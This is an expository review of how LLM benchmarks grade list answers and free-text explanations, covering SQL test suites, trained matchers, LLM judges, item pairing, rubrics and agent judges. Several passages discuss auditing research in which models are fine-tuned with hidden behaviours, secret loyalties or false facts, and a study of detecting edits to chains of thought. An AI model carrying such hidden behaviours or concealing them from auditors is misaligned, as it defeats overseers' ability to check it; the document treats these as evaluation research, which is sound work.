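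Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran base the tolerance on the precision of the reference. They instruct their judge to accept 115k and 124k for "120k", because both round to it, and to reject 113k. The instructions are inconsistent, though, because in another example the judge should accept a height of 1.75 when the reference is 1.73 m.

### Running the answer

If an answer is a program or a database query, the grader can run it and compare the results. Researchers in text-to-SQL, where a model turns questions into SQL database queries, adopted this method after trying stricter rules.

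Comparing queries as strings marks a correct query wrong if its conditions are in a different order. Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark from 2018, therefore used "exact set match", which splits both queries into clauses and checks that they contain the same ones. The "set" is the clauses of one query, not a list of answers. This method accepts reordering but rejects a query that gets the right result through different clauses. The scoring script was also too lenient. It ignored constants, so a query for people over 34 could match one for people over 50. Because of a bug, it also ignored the conditions that link one table to another.

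Zhong, Yu and Klein fixed the bug and then measured the errors of exact set match on 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard (*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, 2020). The metric's false negative rate (correct queries marked wrong) was 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case. It scored one system eight points below its true accuracy of 61% and ranked five less accurate systems above it. The metric was also less reliable on complex queries, so its errors would matter more as systems improved.

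Running both queries on a single database has the opposite weakness. If nobody in the database is exactly 34, "over 34" and "34 or over" return the same names. No program can decide in general whether two queries agree on every possible database. Zhong and colleagues instead built a test suite, a small collection of databases chosen to expose differences:

1. Make near misses of the correct query by changing one thing at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name. Each query had 94 near misses on average.
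2. Generate 1,000 random databases with the right structure. Include values from the correct query and close variants, so that people aged 33, 34 and 35 are likely to appear.
3. Keep a database only if it exposes a near miss that the databases already kept do not.
4. Accept a model's query only if it returns the same result as the correct one on every database kept.

A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the near misses from the original query, while the 1,000 random databases together distinguished more than 99%. Some of the remaining near misses meant the same as the original query. Zhong and colleagues also checked 100 queries on which the test suite and exact set match disagreed, and the test suite was right every time. Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. A suite can still accept a wrong query if its results differ from the correct query's only on databases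 outside the suite, but equivalent queries will always return the same results.

The library could use the same method if models submitted each new rule as a short program. A test loan returned on day 17 would distinguish the 21-day limit from the 14-day one, because it is late only under the 14-day limit. Testing with a loan returned on day 10 wouldn't help, since it is on time under both.

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) found a larger gap between matching the reference query and returning the right results in static analysis, the inspection of program code without running it. Models wrote queries for the analysis tool Joern, with three attempts at each of 20 tasks. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries directly, 16 of its 60 attempts (26.7%) were identical to the reference and 26 (43.3%) returned the right results, so string comparison would have missed ten of the 26 successes.

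With only 20 tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. Narasimhan also ran each pair of queries on a single codebase, so some matches may be coincidences. The gap was smaller when the model only filled in a structured form and a program wrote the query, because the program always words the same request the same way.

### Trained matchers and LLM verdicts

Most list items are not programs, so a grader cannot compare them by running them. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do the comparison. They collected answers from 36 models on 15 benchmarks and had a larger language model label them as right or wrong. They then used about a million of these labelled answers to train the small model, an encoder, which classifies text but does not generate any. It has 210 million parameters, took about 20 GPU-hours to train and needs about a fifth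 of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

They compared it with fixed rules that extract the final answer and check it by exact match, word overlap or a mathematics checker, depending on the task. The table shows how often each method agreed with the larger model's labels.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Trained encoder | Qwen-3 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
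| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 67.0% | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| SQuAD-v2 (reading comprehension) | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% |

Training made the difference, rather than the choice of a small model. Qwen-3 0.6B, which is nearly three times the encoder's size, matched only 50.2% of the MMLU labels before training on the same data and 94.3% afterwards.

The fixed rules also distorted rankings. On multiple-choice questions, they moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models, even though they extracted nearly all of its answers. On reading comprehension, they lowered Gemma-3 27B's accuracy by 28.7 points, again because matching failed, not extraction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of these errors to wordy answers that followed the required format but did not match the reference closely enough.

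Their figures measure agreement with another language model. Eleven people checked 3,212 of that model's labels and agreed with 97.5% of them, so the labels are a good stand-in for human grades. But the encoder's advantage over a much larger judge on reading comprehension may partly reflect patterns it learned from the model that labelled its training data. The benchmarks also all use single answers rather than lists. At SQuAD-v2's 11% error rate, a ten-item list would contain about one wrong verdict.

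An LLM judge needs no training and can handle wording that nobody anticipated. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use examples to instruct theirs to accept "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", but not the right team with the wrong years. However, an LLM judge requires a call to a large model for every comparison, and the number of comparisons grows quickly unless an earlier step narrows them down.

### Which item to compare with which

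Because the items have no order, any submitted item could match any reference item. Five submitted items and four reference items make 20 possible pairs. The longest reference list in *KnowledgeBerg* has 161 items, so checking every pair for an equally long answer would take 25,921 comparisons.

Showing the judge both complete lists would take only one call, but the verdicts agree poorly with human grades. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that a judge that sees everything at once tends to approve the list when most of it looks plausible and to overlook individual inventions and gaps. Their method for *ListQA* pairs the items first:

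1. **Parse the list.** A pattern finds each line that begins with a number and a full stop, and takes everything up to the next such line as one item. A second pattern reads details listed under the item, such as a start year. Text outside this structure earns nothing. A model that named three basketball teams but described their tournament results in a sentence after the list got no credit for the results.
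2. **Measure word overlap.** A program computes ROUGE-1 for every pair of submitted and reference items. This is twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both.
3. **Choose the pairs.** The program finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. Mathematicians call this the linear sum assignment problem, and the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm solves it exactly. Its running time grows with the cube of the list's length, which is trivial for ten items.
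4. **Judge each pair.** An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect. Submitted items without a partner count as incorrect.
5. **Compute F1** from the number of correct pairs and the lengths of the two lists.

In the library example, suppose a model submits four items for three reference items. The table gives the word overlap for each pair.

| Submitted item | "loan period now 14 days" | "fines start after three days" | "reserved books cannot be renewed" |
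|---|---|---|---|
| "fines begin after three days" | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0 |
| "loans now last 14 days" | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0 |
| "new books cannot be reserved" | 0 | 0 | **0.8** |
| "members must show a card" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best pairing, in bold, has a total overlap of 2.2 and leaves the last submitted item unmatched. A good judge accepts the first two pairs but rejects the third, because a ban on reserving new books is different from a ban on renewing reserved ones. Two of the four submitted items and two of the three reference items are then correct, so F1 is 0.57. Accepting every pair with an overlap above 0.5 would pass all three and raise F1 to 0.86.

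The judge here makes three calls instead of twelve. The 9,045 questions in *ListQA* have reference lists that average 4.67 items, so the method needs at most about 42,000 calls for each model tested.

The shortcut misses matches between items with no words in common, because it never sends those pairs to the judge. For example, the judge would not compare "Holland" with "the Netherlands", or "books are due back after two weeks" with "the loan period falls from 21 days to 14". Such matches are rare in *ListQA*, where most items are names, dates or titles, but they would be common with free-text explanations.

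### How closely the ListQA scores follow human grades

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran collected three models' answers to about 200 questions and had people grade all 3,313 submitted items. They then computed F1 for each of the 571 answers twice, once from the human verdicts and once from the judge's. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.965 and a rank correlation of 0.956.

| Model | F1 from human grades | F1 from the judge | Correlation |
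|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.951 |

The judge scored all three models slightly lower than people did but ranked them in the same order. The gap was largest on questions that ask for details about each item, where the average F1 was 0.160 from the judge and 0.185 from people. On plain lists, the averages were 0.388 and 0.406.

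The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of individual items. A rule that accepted every pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5 agreed with them on 89.3%, so for short factual items the judge was only a few points better than counting words. Both percentages are inflated, because roughly seven in ten items were wrong and a grader that rejected everything would score about 70%. The judge still scored higher on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0.793 against 0.735).

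The pairing step caused almost no errors. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked the 3,313 pairings by hand and found that 3,303 (99.7%) were right. They also tried pairing items by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), which changed the overall scores of two models by less than 0.002.

Smaller judges gave nearly the same results. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers with three versions of Qwen 3.5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave scores that differed from the default judge's by 0.022 per answer on average, and the two judges' rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.972. When they ran the default judge five times on each of three models, no model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017.

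The evidence for the smaller judges is weaker than for the default one because it comes from one model's answers and measures agreement with the default judge, so it would miss any mistakes the smaller judges share with the default. The people who graded the 3,313 items followed the judge's written criteria. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applied those criteria much as people would, but doesn't test whether the criteria are right.

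### Rules first, then a judge

Like *KnowledgeBerg*, *SLEUTHBENCH* applies fixed rules first and sends a judge only what remains, but the two give the rules different powers.

*KnowledgeBerg* uses string matching to accept items but not to reject them. Any item without a match after normalisation goes to the judge, Qwen3-30B. The judge receives all of an answer's unmatched items and the reference list in a single call, and returns true or false for each item. The prompt tells the judge to accept translations, abbreviations and alternative names, and to answer false if unsure, which favours false rejects over false accepts.

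Jia and colleagues use the rules to reject answers as well as accept them. If an answer is clearly a number, or a column name with a value, a program makes the final decision. All other answers go to GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. These apparently include lists of row numbers and pairs of column names, which a program could compare without error. The judge can also return "partial", for example when an answer names one of two columns, but only fully correct answers count towards accuracy. When models had only a Python tool, 543 of 840 answers were correct and 55 were partial. Half credit for partial answers would have raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.9%.

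Rules can safely reject a match when the format allows no variation, as with a bare number, but using them to reject names or phrases leads to the mistakes that Epstein found. Rules that can only accept matches still need to be strict, because no judge reviews the items they accept.

### Duplicates, merged items and levels of detail

A one-to-one pairing assumes that each submitted item corresponds to at most one reference item, and vice versa. Models often break this assumption by repeating an item, combining two or splitting one.

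Suppose the correct answer is rules 2, 5 and 9, and a model lists all three but repeats rule 9. *KnowledgeBerg* removes exact repeats before scoring, so F1 is 1. *ListQA* counts the repeat as an extra item because no correct item is left to match it, which lowers F1 to 0.86. Either policy is defensible, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

Repeats in different words are harder to detect. Suppose the reference is Myanmar, Laos and Nepal, and a model answers "Myanmar, Burma". *KnowledgeBerg*'s string rule matches "Myanmar", and its judge can correctly mark "Burma" as matching something on the list, but it does not identify which item. Unless the program can determine this another way, it may pair "Burma" with Laos or Nepal, giving an F1 of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Limiting each reference item to one match prevents this only if the judge also identifies the item it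 matched.

Answers that merge several items on one line tend to lose credit. If a model writes "rules 2 and 5" on one line and "rule 9" on the next, it has found all three changes, but a one-to-one pairing can credit at most two, for an F1 of 0.8. *ListQA*'s judge may be stricter, because it sees only one reference item at a time and is told to reject information it cannot check against that item. If it rejects the merged line, F1 falls to 0.4. Splitting one item across several lines has a similar effect, since only one of the pieces can match and the others count as extras.

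Differences in detail can cause grading problems even when the items match. *ListQA* grades an item and its details together. For a question about new Californian stadiums, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the year, city, capacity and type of San Francisco's Chase Center but named only one of its two home teams, so the whole item counted as wrong. Scoring each detail separately would have given credit for the others. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's string-based recall score does this, but it ignores which item each detail belongs to.

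The judge's instructions also don't make clear whether extra details make an item incorrect. In one example, "Malia Obama" with a date of birth is marked correct, although the reference has only the name. In another, an answer that gives the New England Patriots with the right years is marked incorrect because it adds Super Bowl wins and other statistics that the reference lacks.

Benchmark designers can prevent many of these problems by writing questions that ask for one change per line and name the details to include. If models still merge or split items, a grader can let one submitted item match several reference items. The grader then needs a separate penalty for padding, because otherwise a single line naming all ten rules would earn credit for every change.

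## Judging free-text explanations of a change against a reference

After pairing a submitted change with a reference change, a grader still has to decide whether the explanation is right. Counting the words it shares with the reference isn't enough. "Books are due back after two weeks" is a correct explanation of rule 2, though it shares no words with the reference, "the loan period falls from 21 days to 14". "The loan period rises from 14 days to 21" gets the change backwards, yet eight of its nine words are in the reference.

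Taking word order into account doesn't help enough. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares passages from scientific papers using word-level Levenshtein similarity, which is sensitive to word order. This measure takes the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, divides it by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. *FLAWS* counts anything above 0.5 as a match, which is reasonable for quotations, where a right answer repeats the wording of the reference. Here, that threshold would accept the backwards explanation, which scores 0.67, and reject the correct one, which scores 0.

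### The parts of a change

An explanation of a change can make several separate claims, and a model may get some of them right and others wrong.

| Part | Rule 2 | Rule 5 | Rule 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The loan period | The start of fines | Renewals |
| Direction | Shorter | Later | From allowed to forbidden |
| Amount | From 21 days to 14 | From no delay to three days | None |
| Condition | None | The book is overdue | Someone else has reserved the book |
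| Effect | A book borrowed on the 1st is due on the 15th, not the 22nd | A book returned two days late costs nothing | The reader has to return the book on time |

The parts overlap, because "from 21 days to 14" also gives the direction, and anyone who knows the new rule can work out its effect. A rubric with one point per part would penalise a short, precise answer for leaving out an obvious consequence. It is better to treat a correct effect as another way of stating the rule. Direction should still be judged separately, because "loans are shorter now" is partly right even without the numbers.

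An explanation of a change can also include its cause. A model that can only try out the library system can't learn why the engineer changed it, so any cause it gives is a guess. In other tasks, the cause is the whole answer. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) deals with changepoints, which are moments when a series of measurements shifts, such as the fall in Japan's nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. The language model is given the date, size and direction of each shift and has to supply only the event behind it.

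Some tasks only require the model to locate the change. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) insert, delete or reword one step in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They then tell the model what kind of edit they made and ask it to find the step. *FLAWS* has 713 test cases, each with one error that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro planted in a recent machine learning paper. The tested models have to quote the passages with the most serious errors, but they earn credit even if they misunderstand what is wrong.

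Other work examines what training did to a model. Fine-tuning is further training, often on a small, specialised dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had an agent investigate 33 fine-tuned models and describe what each had been trained to do. In *AuditBench*, the agent has to name a hidden behaviour and is also instructed to say what triggers it.

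All five studies use a language model as the judge. The table shows how they set it up.

| Study | What the judge compares | What counts as a match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napa and colleagues | The passage the model names and the edited text | Both refer to the same part of the reasoning | Correct or incorrect |
| Lukassen and colleagues | The whole explanation and the documented event | The same underlying event or cause | Correct or incorrect |
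| Xi and colleagues | All quoted passages and all passages affected by the planted error | The same passage, or one inside the other | Correct or incorrect for each quotation |
| Minder and colleagues | The agent's description and the true training objective | Set by a rubric for each type of model | 1 to 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | All of the agent's guesses, up to ten, and the true behaviour | A guess that strongly implies the behaviour | 1 or 0 for the whole list |

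### What the judge reads

Napa and colleagues have the model return the passage it thinks was edited and its reason for choosing it in separate fields. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives only that passage and the text the researchers edited, each cut to 1,000 characters. The reason therefore can't affect the grade, whether it is a persuasive argument for the wrong passage or a mistaken argument for the right one.

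This design makes it hard to get credit for finding a deletion. The reference is the deleted step, which the model can't quote because it's gone. If the model quotes the sentences on either side of the gap, it has found the right place, but the judge can't confirm this without seeing the rest of the reasoning. To get credit, the model has to infer what was in the missing step. In one published success, Kimi K2.5 identified that the reasoning went from answer option G to I without discussing H.

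On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, four models found between 42.5% and 89.5% of the inserted steps, but only a few percent of the deleted or reworded ones. Each figure is the share of answers in which the judge matched the named passage to the edit, whatever reason the model gave. The score for deletions may understate how often models noticed a gap. The scores for insertions are easier to interpret, but they only show how well models spot an off-topic sentence, because the inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Napa and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

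A judge that reads a whole explanation may have to grade an explanation that names several possible causes. Lukassen and colleagues allow this by asking the explaining model to suggest "possible causes". Their judge must decide whether the explanation "correctly identifies" the event, but its instructions don't cover an explanation that lists three events, only one of which is right. If the judge accepts such lists, a model can raise its score by naming every major event of the year. Asking for one main cause in a separate field would prevent this, and the judge could then read only that field.

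### What counts as a match

Every judge prompt has to allow different wording and limit how vague an answer may be. Napa and colleagues tell their judge to accept a passage described in other words but to reject generic answers such as "the instructions were modified". Sheshadri and colleagues tell theirs that vague or general observations are not enough and that a guess must capture the core of the behaviour.

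Without examples, the judge has to decide for itself how vague is too vague. In a single-turn version of their task, Sheshadri and colleagues give the investigator an example of a specific enough answer ("The model inserts pro-nuclear energy arguments into unrelated conversations") and one that is too vague ("The model is biased"). The judge prompt used for their main results has no such examples. It also doesn't mention triggers, although the investigator's instructions require one. If a model flatters users only when they ask about their own writing, and the investigator reports that it always flatters them, the prompt doesn't specify whether that counts as correct.

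Sheshadri and colleagues also use a more lenient standard when developing their investigation tools. They ask a judge whether a tool's output would help an auditor who knows nothing about the behaviour. An output passes if it points to the right subject area and further investigation would probably uncover the behaviour. For example, a hint that a model treats one country differently could pass even if it didn't reveal the secret loyalty. A tool can therefore do well on this measure without raising the investigator's success rate, because the investigator still has to turn the hint into a specific guess.

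A reference can restate the change instead of explaining it. One of the seven series that Lukassen and colleagues use records ozone over Antarctica, which stopped falling in the 1990s. They list the event as "Peak Depletion (1993)", but their description of the data attributes the turning point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted ozone-destroying chemicals. A judge that receives only the listed event may wrongly reject an explanation that credits the treaty, even though that explanation is better than the reference. One such error matters a good deal when there are only seven series.

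The *FLAWS* prompt tells the judge not to assess the errors itself and to check only whether the quotations come from the same passages. This keeps the judge from giving credit for a genuine flaw that was already in the paper. However, a model can quote the right passage, misdescribe the error and still succeed, because neither the judge nor the string comparison uses the explanation that the model writes.

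### Verdict scales and output formats

A binary verdict is easy to average, but it hides how much of an explanation was right. A three-way scale adds "partial", as in the mixed grader of Jia and colleagues, without saying which part was missing. Minder and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the agent found nothing correct, and the meaning of the higher scores depends on how the model was trained:

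- For a model trained on false facts, a 2 requires the general topic, such as baking. Higher scores require specific facts, such as the advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. Each of these models has between five and 15 key facts.
- For a model trained on harmful advice, a 2 requires either the subject, such as medicine, or the fact that the advice was bad. Higher scores require both, plus the exact kind of training data and the bad behaviour that spread beyond it.
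- For a model trained to make users guess a secret word, a 2 requires something roughly related to the word. A 5 requires both the word and the game.

The scale lets readers see how much a result depends on the score they require for success. Minder and colleagues compare agents that could only chat with the models to agents that also received information about how fine-tuning had changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads text.

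| Agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation information, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation information, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The best agent identified the broad objective 91% of the time but described the details well only 30% of the time. A binary judge could have produced either score, depending on how its prompt defined a correct description. The activation information helped at both thresholds. The claim that it makes agents 30 times better at finding details uses a baseline of 1%, so the exact ratio is not reliable.

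A score of 3 for a secret-word model and a score of 3 for a false-fact model don't represent the same amount of knowledge, so averages across the types depend on the mix of models. Even within one type, the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Minder and colleagues partly avoid these problems by also fitting a statistical model that uses only the order of the scores and accounts for the type of model.

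They repeated the grading with two other language models and found no clear difference between the three graders. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one grader's biases, but all three may make the same mistakes.

The output format determines how easily someone can check a verdict. The judge in Napa and colleagues' study can write at most 16 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is enough for a one-letter grade but little else. Lukassen and colleagues ask their judge for a single word. Both studies set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation between runs but does not make a verdict correct.

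Sheshadri and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It reasons first, then writes two or three sentences, quotes the matching guess if there is one, and ends with a 1 or a 0. This costs more, but the quote shows which of the ten guesses earned the credit. Someone who doubts a verdict can compare that guess with the true behaviour without reading the other nine.

### Combining verdicts on several guesses

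*FLAWS* and *AuditBench* allow a model up to ten attempts and count one match as a success. Xi and colleagues limit the length of each quotation so that a model can't succeed by quoting the whole paper. They also ask for the most serious errors first, which lets them report how many cases a model would have got right with fewer attempts.

| Model | Quotations per paper | First only | First three | Up to ten |
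|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

DeepSeek and Grok are tied after three quotations, but DeepSeek finishes 12 points ahead. Grok usually stops after about five quotations, so it has fewer chances to succeed. This rule doesn't penalize wrong quotations, although a human reviewer would have to spend some time checking them. The final column therefore measures both a model's skill and how many guesses it makes.

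Xi and colleagues also combine two graders, counting a quotation if its Levenshtein similarity exceeds 0.5 or the judge accepts it. In one of their examples, the judge rejects all seven of Grok 4's quotations, and Grok 4 succeeds only because the sixth has a similarity of 0.62.

They chose this rule after a pilot with 190 answers, 42 of which a person had accepted. The counts in the table follow from the rates they report.

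| Grader | Correct answers accepted, out of 42 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | 33 | 15 |
| LLM judge | 26 | 15 |
| Either one | 38 | 18 |

Counting an answer as correct if either grader accepts it recovers most of the correct answers that one grader misses and adds only a few false accepts. But the combined grader accepted 56 answers, compared with the person's 42, so it overstated the models' success by a third.

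The combined grader scored much better in a later check, accepting 62 of 63 correct answers and only six of 190 wrong ones. However, Xi and colleagues had left out 32 answers on which their two human annotators disagreed. Those were probably the hardest to grade, so the check likely overstates the grader's accuracy. The error rate on new answers is probably between the two results.

### Five explanations of rule 9

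The reference explanation for rule 9 is "a reader can no longer renew a book that someone else has reserved". Suppose five models identify rule 9 and explain it as follows:

- **Paraphrase:** "If another reader is waiting for a book, you can't extend your loan of it any more."
- **Too general:** "Renewals are more restricted than before."
- **Too specific:** "A reader can no longer renew a novel that someone else has reserved."
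- **Wrong direction:** "A reader can now renew a book even if someone else has reserved it."
- **Invented cause:** "A reader can no longer renew a book that someone else has reserved, because people complained about long waits."

A simple binary prompt might tell the judge to accept an answer that describes the same change as the reference, in any words, and to reject one that is vague or describes a different change. With a part-by-part rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each claim and lists anything that the reference doesn't support. Rule 9 involves no amount, so the rubric leaves that part out. The table shows the verdicts of a judge that follows its instructions perfectly.

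| Answer | Binary prompt | What changed | Direction | Condition | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Correct | Right | Right | Right | None |
| Too general | Incorrect | Right | Right | Missing | None |
| Too specific | Unclear | Right | Right | Too narrow | None |
| Wrong direction | Incorrect | Right | Wrong | Right | None |
| Invented cause | Correct | Right | Right | Right | The cause |

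The binary prompt doesn't make clear how to grade the answer about novels. That answer is true, since novels are books, but it suggests that other books are exempt, so two judges could reasonably return different verdicts. Adding a sentence to the prompt such as "reject an answer that limits the change to fewer cases than the reference does" would fix this.

The invented cause also has no effect on the grade under this prompt. That is fine if the question asked only for the change, but not if someone will copy the explanation into a report. With the rubric, the grader can record the unsupported claim without deciding how much it should lower the score.

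#### Turning the parts into a score

The simplest method is to score each answer by the share of parts that are right. This gives 1 to both the paraphrase and the answer with the invented cause, and 0.67 to each of the other three. That is a poor result because the vague and backwards answers score the same, although the vague one leaves the librarian uninformed and the backwards one would lead staff to promise renewals that the system refuses.

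A grader can give those two answers different scores by subtracting a point for a wrong part and nothing for a missing one. The vague answer then gets two points out of three, and the backwards one gets one. But if "too narrow" counts as wrong, the answer about novels also gets one, even though it is much less misleading than the backwards answer.

A better rule for this task gives no credit unless both the subject and the direction are right, and uses the remaining parts for partial credit. The backwards answer then scores 0, while the vague answer and the one about novels still score 0.67.

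Each explanation's score feeds into the score for the set. Suppose a model correctly names rules 2, 5 and 9, explains the first two perfectly and gets the direction of rule 9 wrong. If only the rule numbers count, the answer is an exact match with an F1 of 1. If each item also needs a correct explanation, the exact match fails and F1 falls to 0.67. If the model instead gives the vague explanation of rule 9, a version of F1 that counts that item as 0.67 of a match gives 0.89.

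Requiring every part of every explanation to be right is much stricter. The three library changes contain ten scored parts: what changed and the direction for each rule, the amounts for rules 2 and 5, and the conditions for rules 5 and 9. A single false reject among those ten verdicts would fail a perfect answer. A benchmark should publish the verdict on each part along with the final score, both because of this risk and because different users will want different weights.

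### Pairing a closed answer with an explanation

A benchmark can ask for the rule number and a tag, such as "stricter" or "more lenient", score both by rule, and use a judge only for the explanation of the change. *AgenticInterpBench* similarly pairs a free-text explanation with a tag from a fixed set, and scores the tag by rule.

Lukassen and colleagues do much the same with dates. A fixed rule counts a changepoint as found if the reported position is within three data points of the true one, and the judge then grades the explanation. They compare two ways of finding the changepoint. One automatically chooses a single statistical method, and the other takes a vote among an ensemble of ten methods. Three language models then explain each changepoint found.

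| Detection method | Changepoints found | Explanations correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single method | 3 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 21 |
| Ensemble | 6 of 7 | 10 of 18 | 10 of 21 |

The last column is the product of the other two. For the ensemble, 6/7 × 10/18 = 10/21, or 48%. Only the separate scores show that detection is nearly solved on these seven series and that most remaining failures come from the explanations.

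Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's richer output also helps the language models explain the changes, since 56% of explanations were correct, compared with 33%. This evidence is weak because the two percentages cover different numbers of changepoints, and the additional ones may have had better-known causes.

The explanation scores also leave out false alarms. The ensemble reported four changepoints that matched no documented event, and the single method reported one. An invented explanation for one of these would not lower the score, so the 56% does not measure how often the system explains changes that never happened.

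An explanation can also show that a closed answer was right for an incomplete or mistaken reason. In another experiment, Napa and colleagues ask models only whether someone has modified their reasoning, and a fixed rule grades the yes or no. They modify half of the cases, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In one case, they had replaced the entire chain of thought with another model's. Qwen3 correctly answered yes, but its reason was that the answer options had the wrong labels, which was true but only a symptom of the replacement. The fixed rule gives that answer full credit, while a judge with the true edit as its reference could have recorded that the model had noticed a symptom but not the replacement itself.

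The closed part has to be hard to get right by guessing. *AuditBench* has 14 hidden behaviours, and its investigator doesn't receive a list of them. If it had the list and could still submit ten guesses, it would succeed 71% of the time by picking ten at random. Describing the behaviour in its own words, it succeeded only 58% of the time with the best tool.

Pairing can also expose the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model tags the change to rule 2 as "more lenient" and explains that readers can now keep books for longer. The tag is wrong, so an explanation that agrees with it must be wrong too. If the judge accepts the explanation, a program can flag the conflict for a person to check. This method finds only errors about what the tag covers, but it requires no human labels in advance.

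## Graders that work as agents with tools

A judge that grades in a single call has only its prompt and what it learned in training. It can match a paraphrase to a reference, but it can't check facts that the prompt leaves out. Suppose a model explains the change to rule 5 with an example: "Three books returned five days late used to cost £1.50 and now cost 60p." The reference includes only the fact that fines start three days after the due date, not the daily fine, so the judge can't check the amounts. An agent judge with access to the library system could enter the same loans before and after the change and compare the bills.

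An agent judge takes an action, such as opening a file or running code, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it is ready to give a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a judge an agent. At least one step must gather evidence, test a specific point or reconsider a judgment in light of another check, and the result must affect what follows. A judge can meet these conditions without tools, but a poll of several judges that each score the whole answer does not.

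### From checking software to matching lists

The idea of using agents as graders comes from evaluating software. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three coding agents 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to create images with hidden text, and one of its requirements is that the images have 1080p resolution and are in a particular folder, which a grader can check most reliably by opening the folder.

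Three human experts graded the same work. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so they debated until they reached a consensus. The agent judge agreed with that consensus about 90% of the time and a single-call judge about 70%. That 70% is only slightly better than the 63% a judge would get by rejecting everything, because the coding agents met on average only 37% of the requirements when each was counted separately. The agent judge took about two hours to grade the work, compared with 86.5 hours for the experts, a saving of 97.7%.

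According to You and colleagues, tests that removed parts of that judge suggest that its memory of earlier steps helped little and may have carried errors forward.

Later agent judges also evaluate other agents as they work. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review, describes judges that run alongside an agent and monitor each decision. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge enters a simulated world as one of its characters. It might ask another character to fetch a coffee, then watch whether the character does so, since a character may agree to a request without carrying it out.

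Evidence that such judges are reliable is often limited. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) points out that several studies, including the one by Zhuge and colleagues, report reliability as a single figure from a small sample. These studies don't vary task difficulty or test the judge both with and without the correct answers.

In all these cases the judge needs to find out what an agent did, whereas a judge that matches a submitted list to a reference list may already have everything it needs in the prompt.

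### Matching proposed experiments

An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, test whether models can propose good ones. The benchmark has two tasks:

- **AuthorAblation:** the model reads a machine learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. The reference set is the ablations in the full paper, 3.7 on average. There are 83 papers.
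- **ReviewerAblation:** the model reads a full conference submission and proposes up to two ablations that the authors should have run. The reference set is what the official reviewers asked for. There are 350 submissions.

The single-call judge and the agent judge are both modeled on the judge in *PaperBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Starace and colleagues that tests whether AI systems can replicate AI research.

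#### The matching criteria

In AuthorAblation, every ablation has a structured description. It names the part of the method, the action (remove, replace or add) and any replacements to try. Two ablations match only if they concern the same part, one allows the action in the other and, for replacements and additions, they share at least one option. The prompt gives examples, including these:

| Ablation on one side | Ablation on the other | Match? |
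|---|---|---|
| Remove X | Replace X with Y, or remove it | Yes |
| Replace X with Y | Remove X | No |
| Replace X with Y or Z | Replace X with Z or W | Yes |

As in *KnowledgeBerg*, the prompt tells the judge to reject a match if it is unsure. It also lets one ablation match several in the other set if together they meet the criteria. A model therefore doesn't lose credit for splitting an experiment in two, as it would under the one-to-one pairing in *ListQA*.

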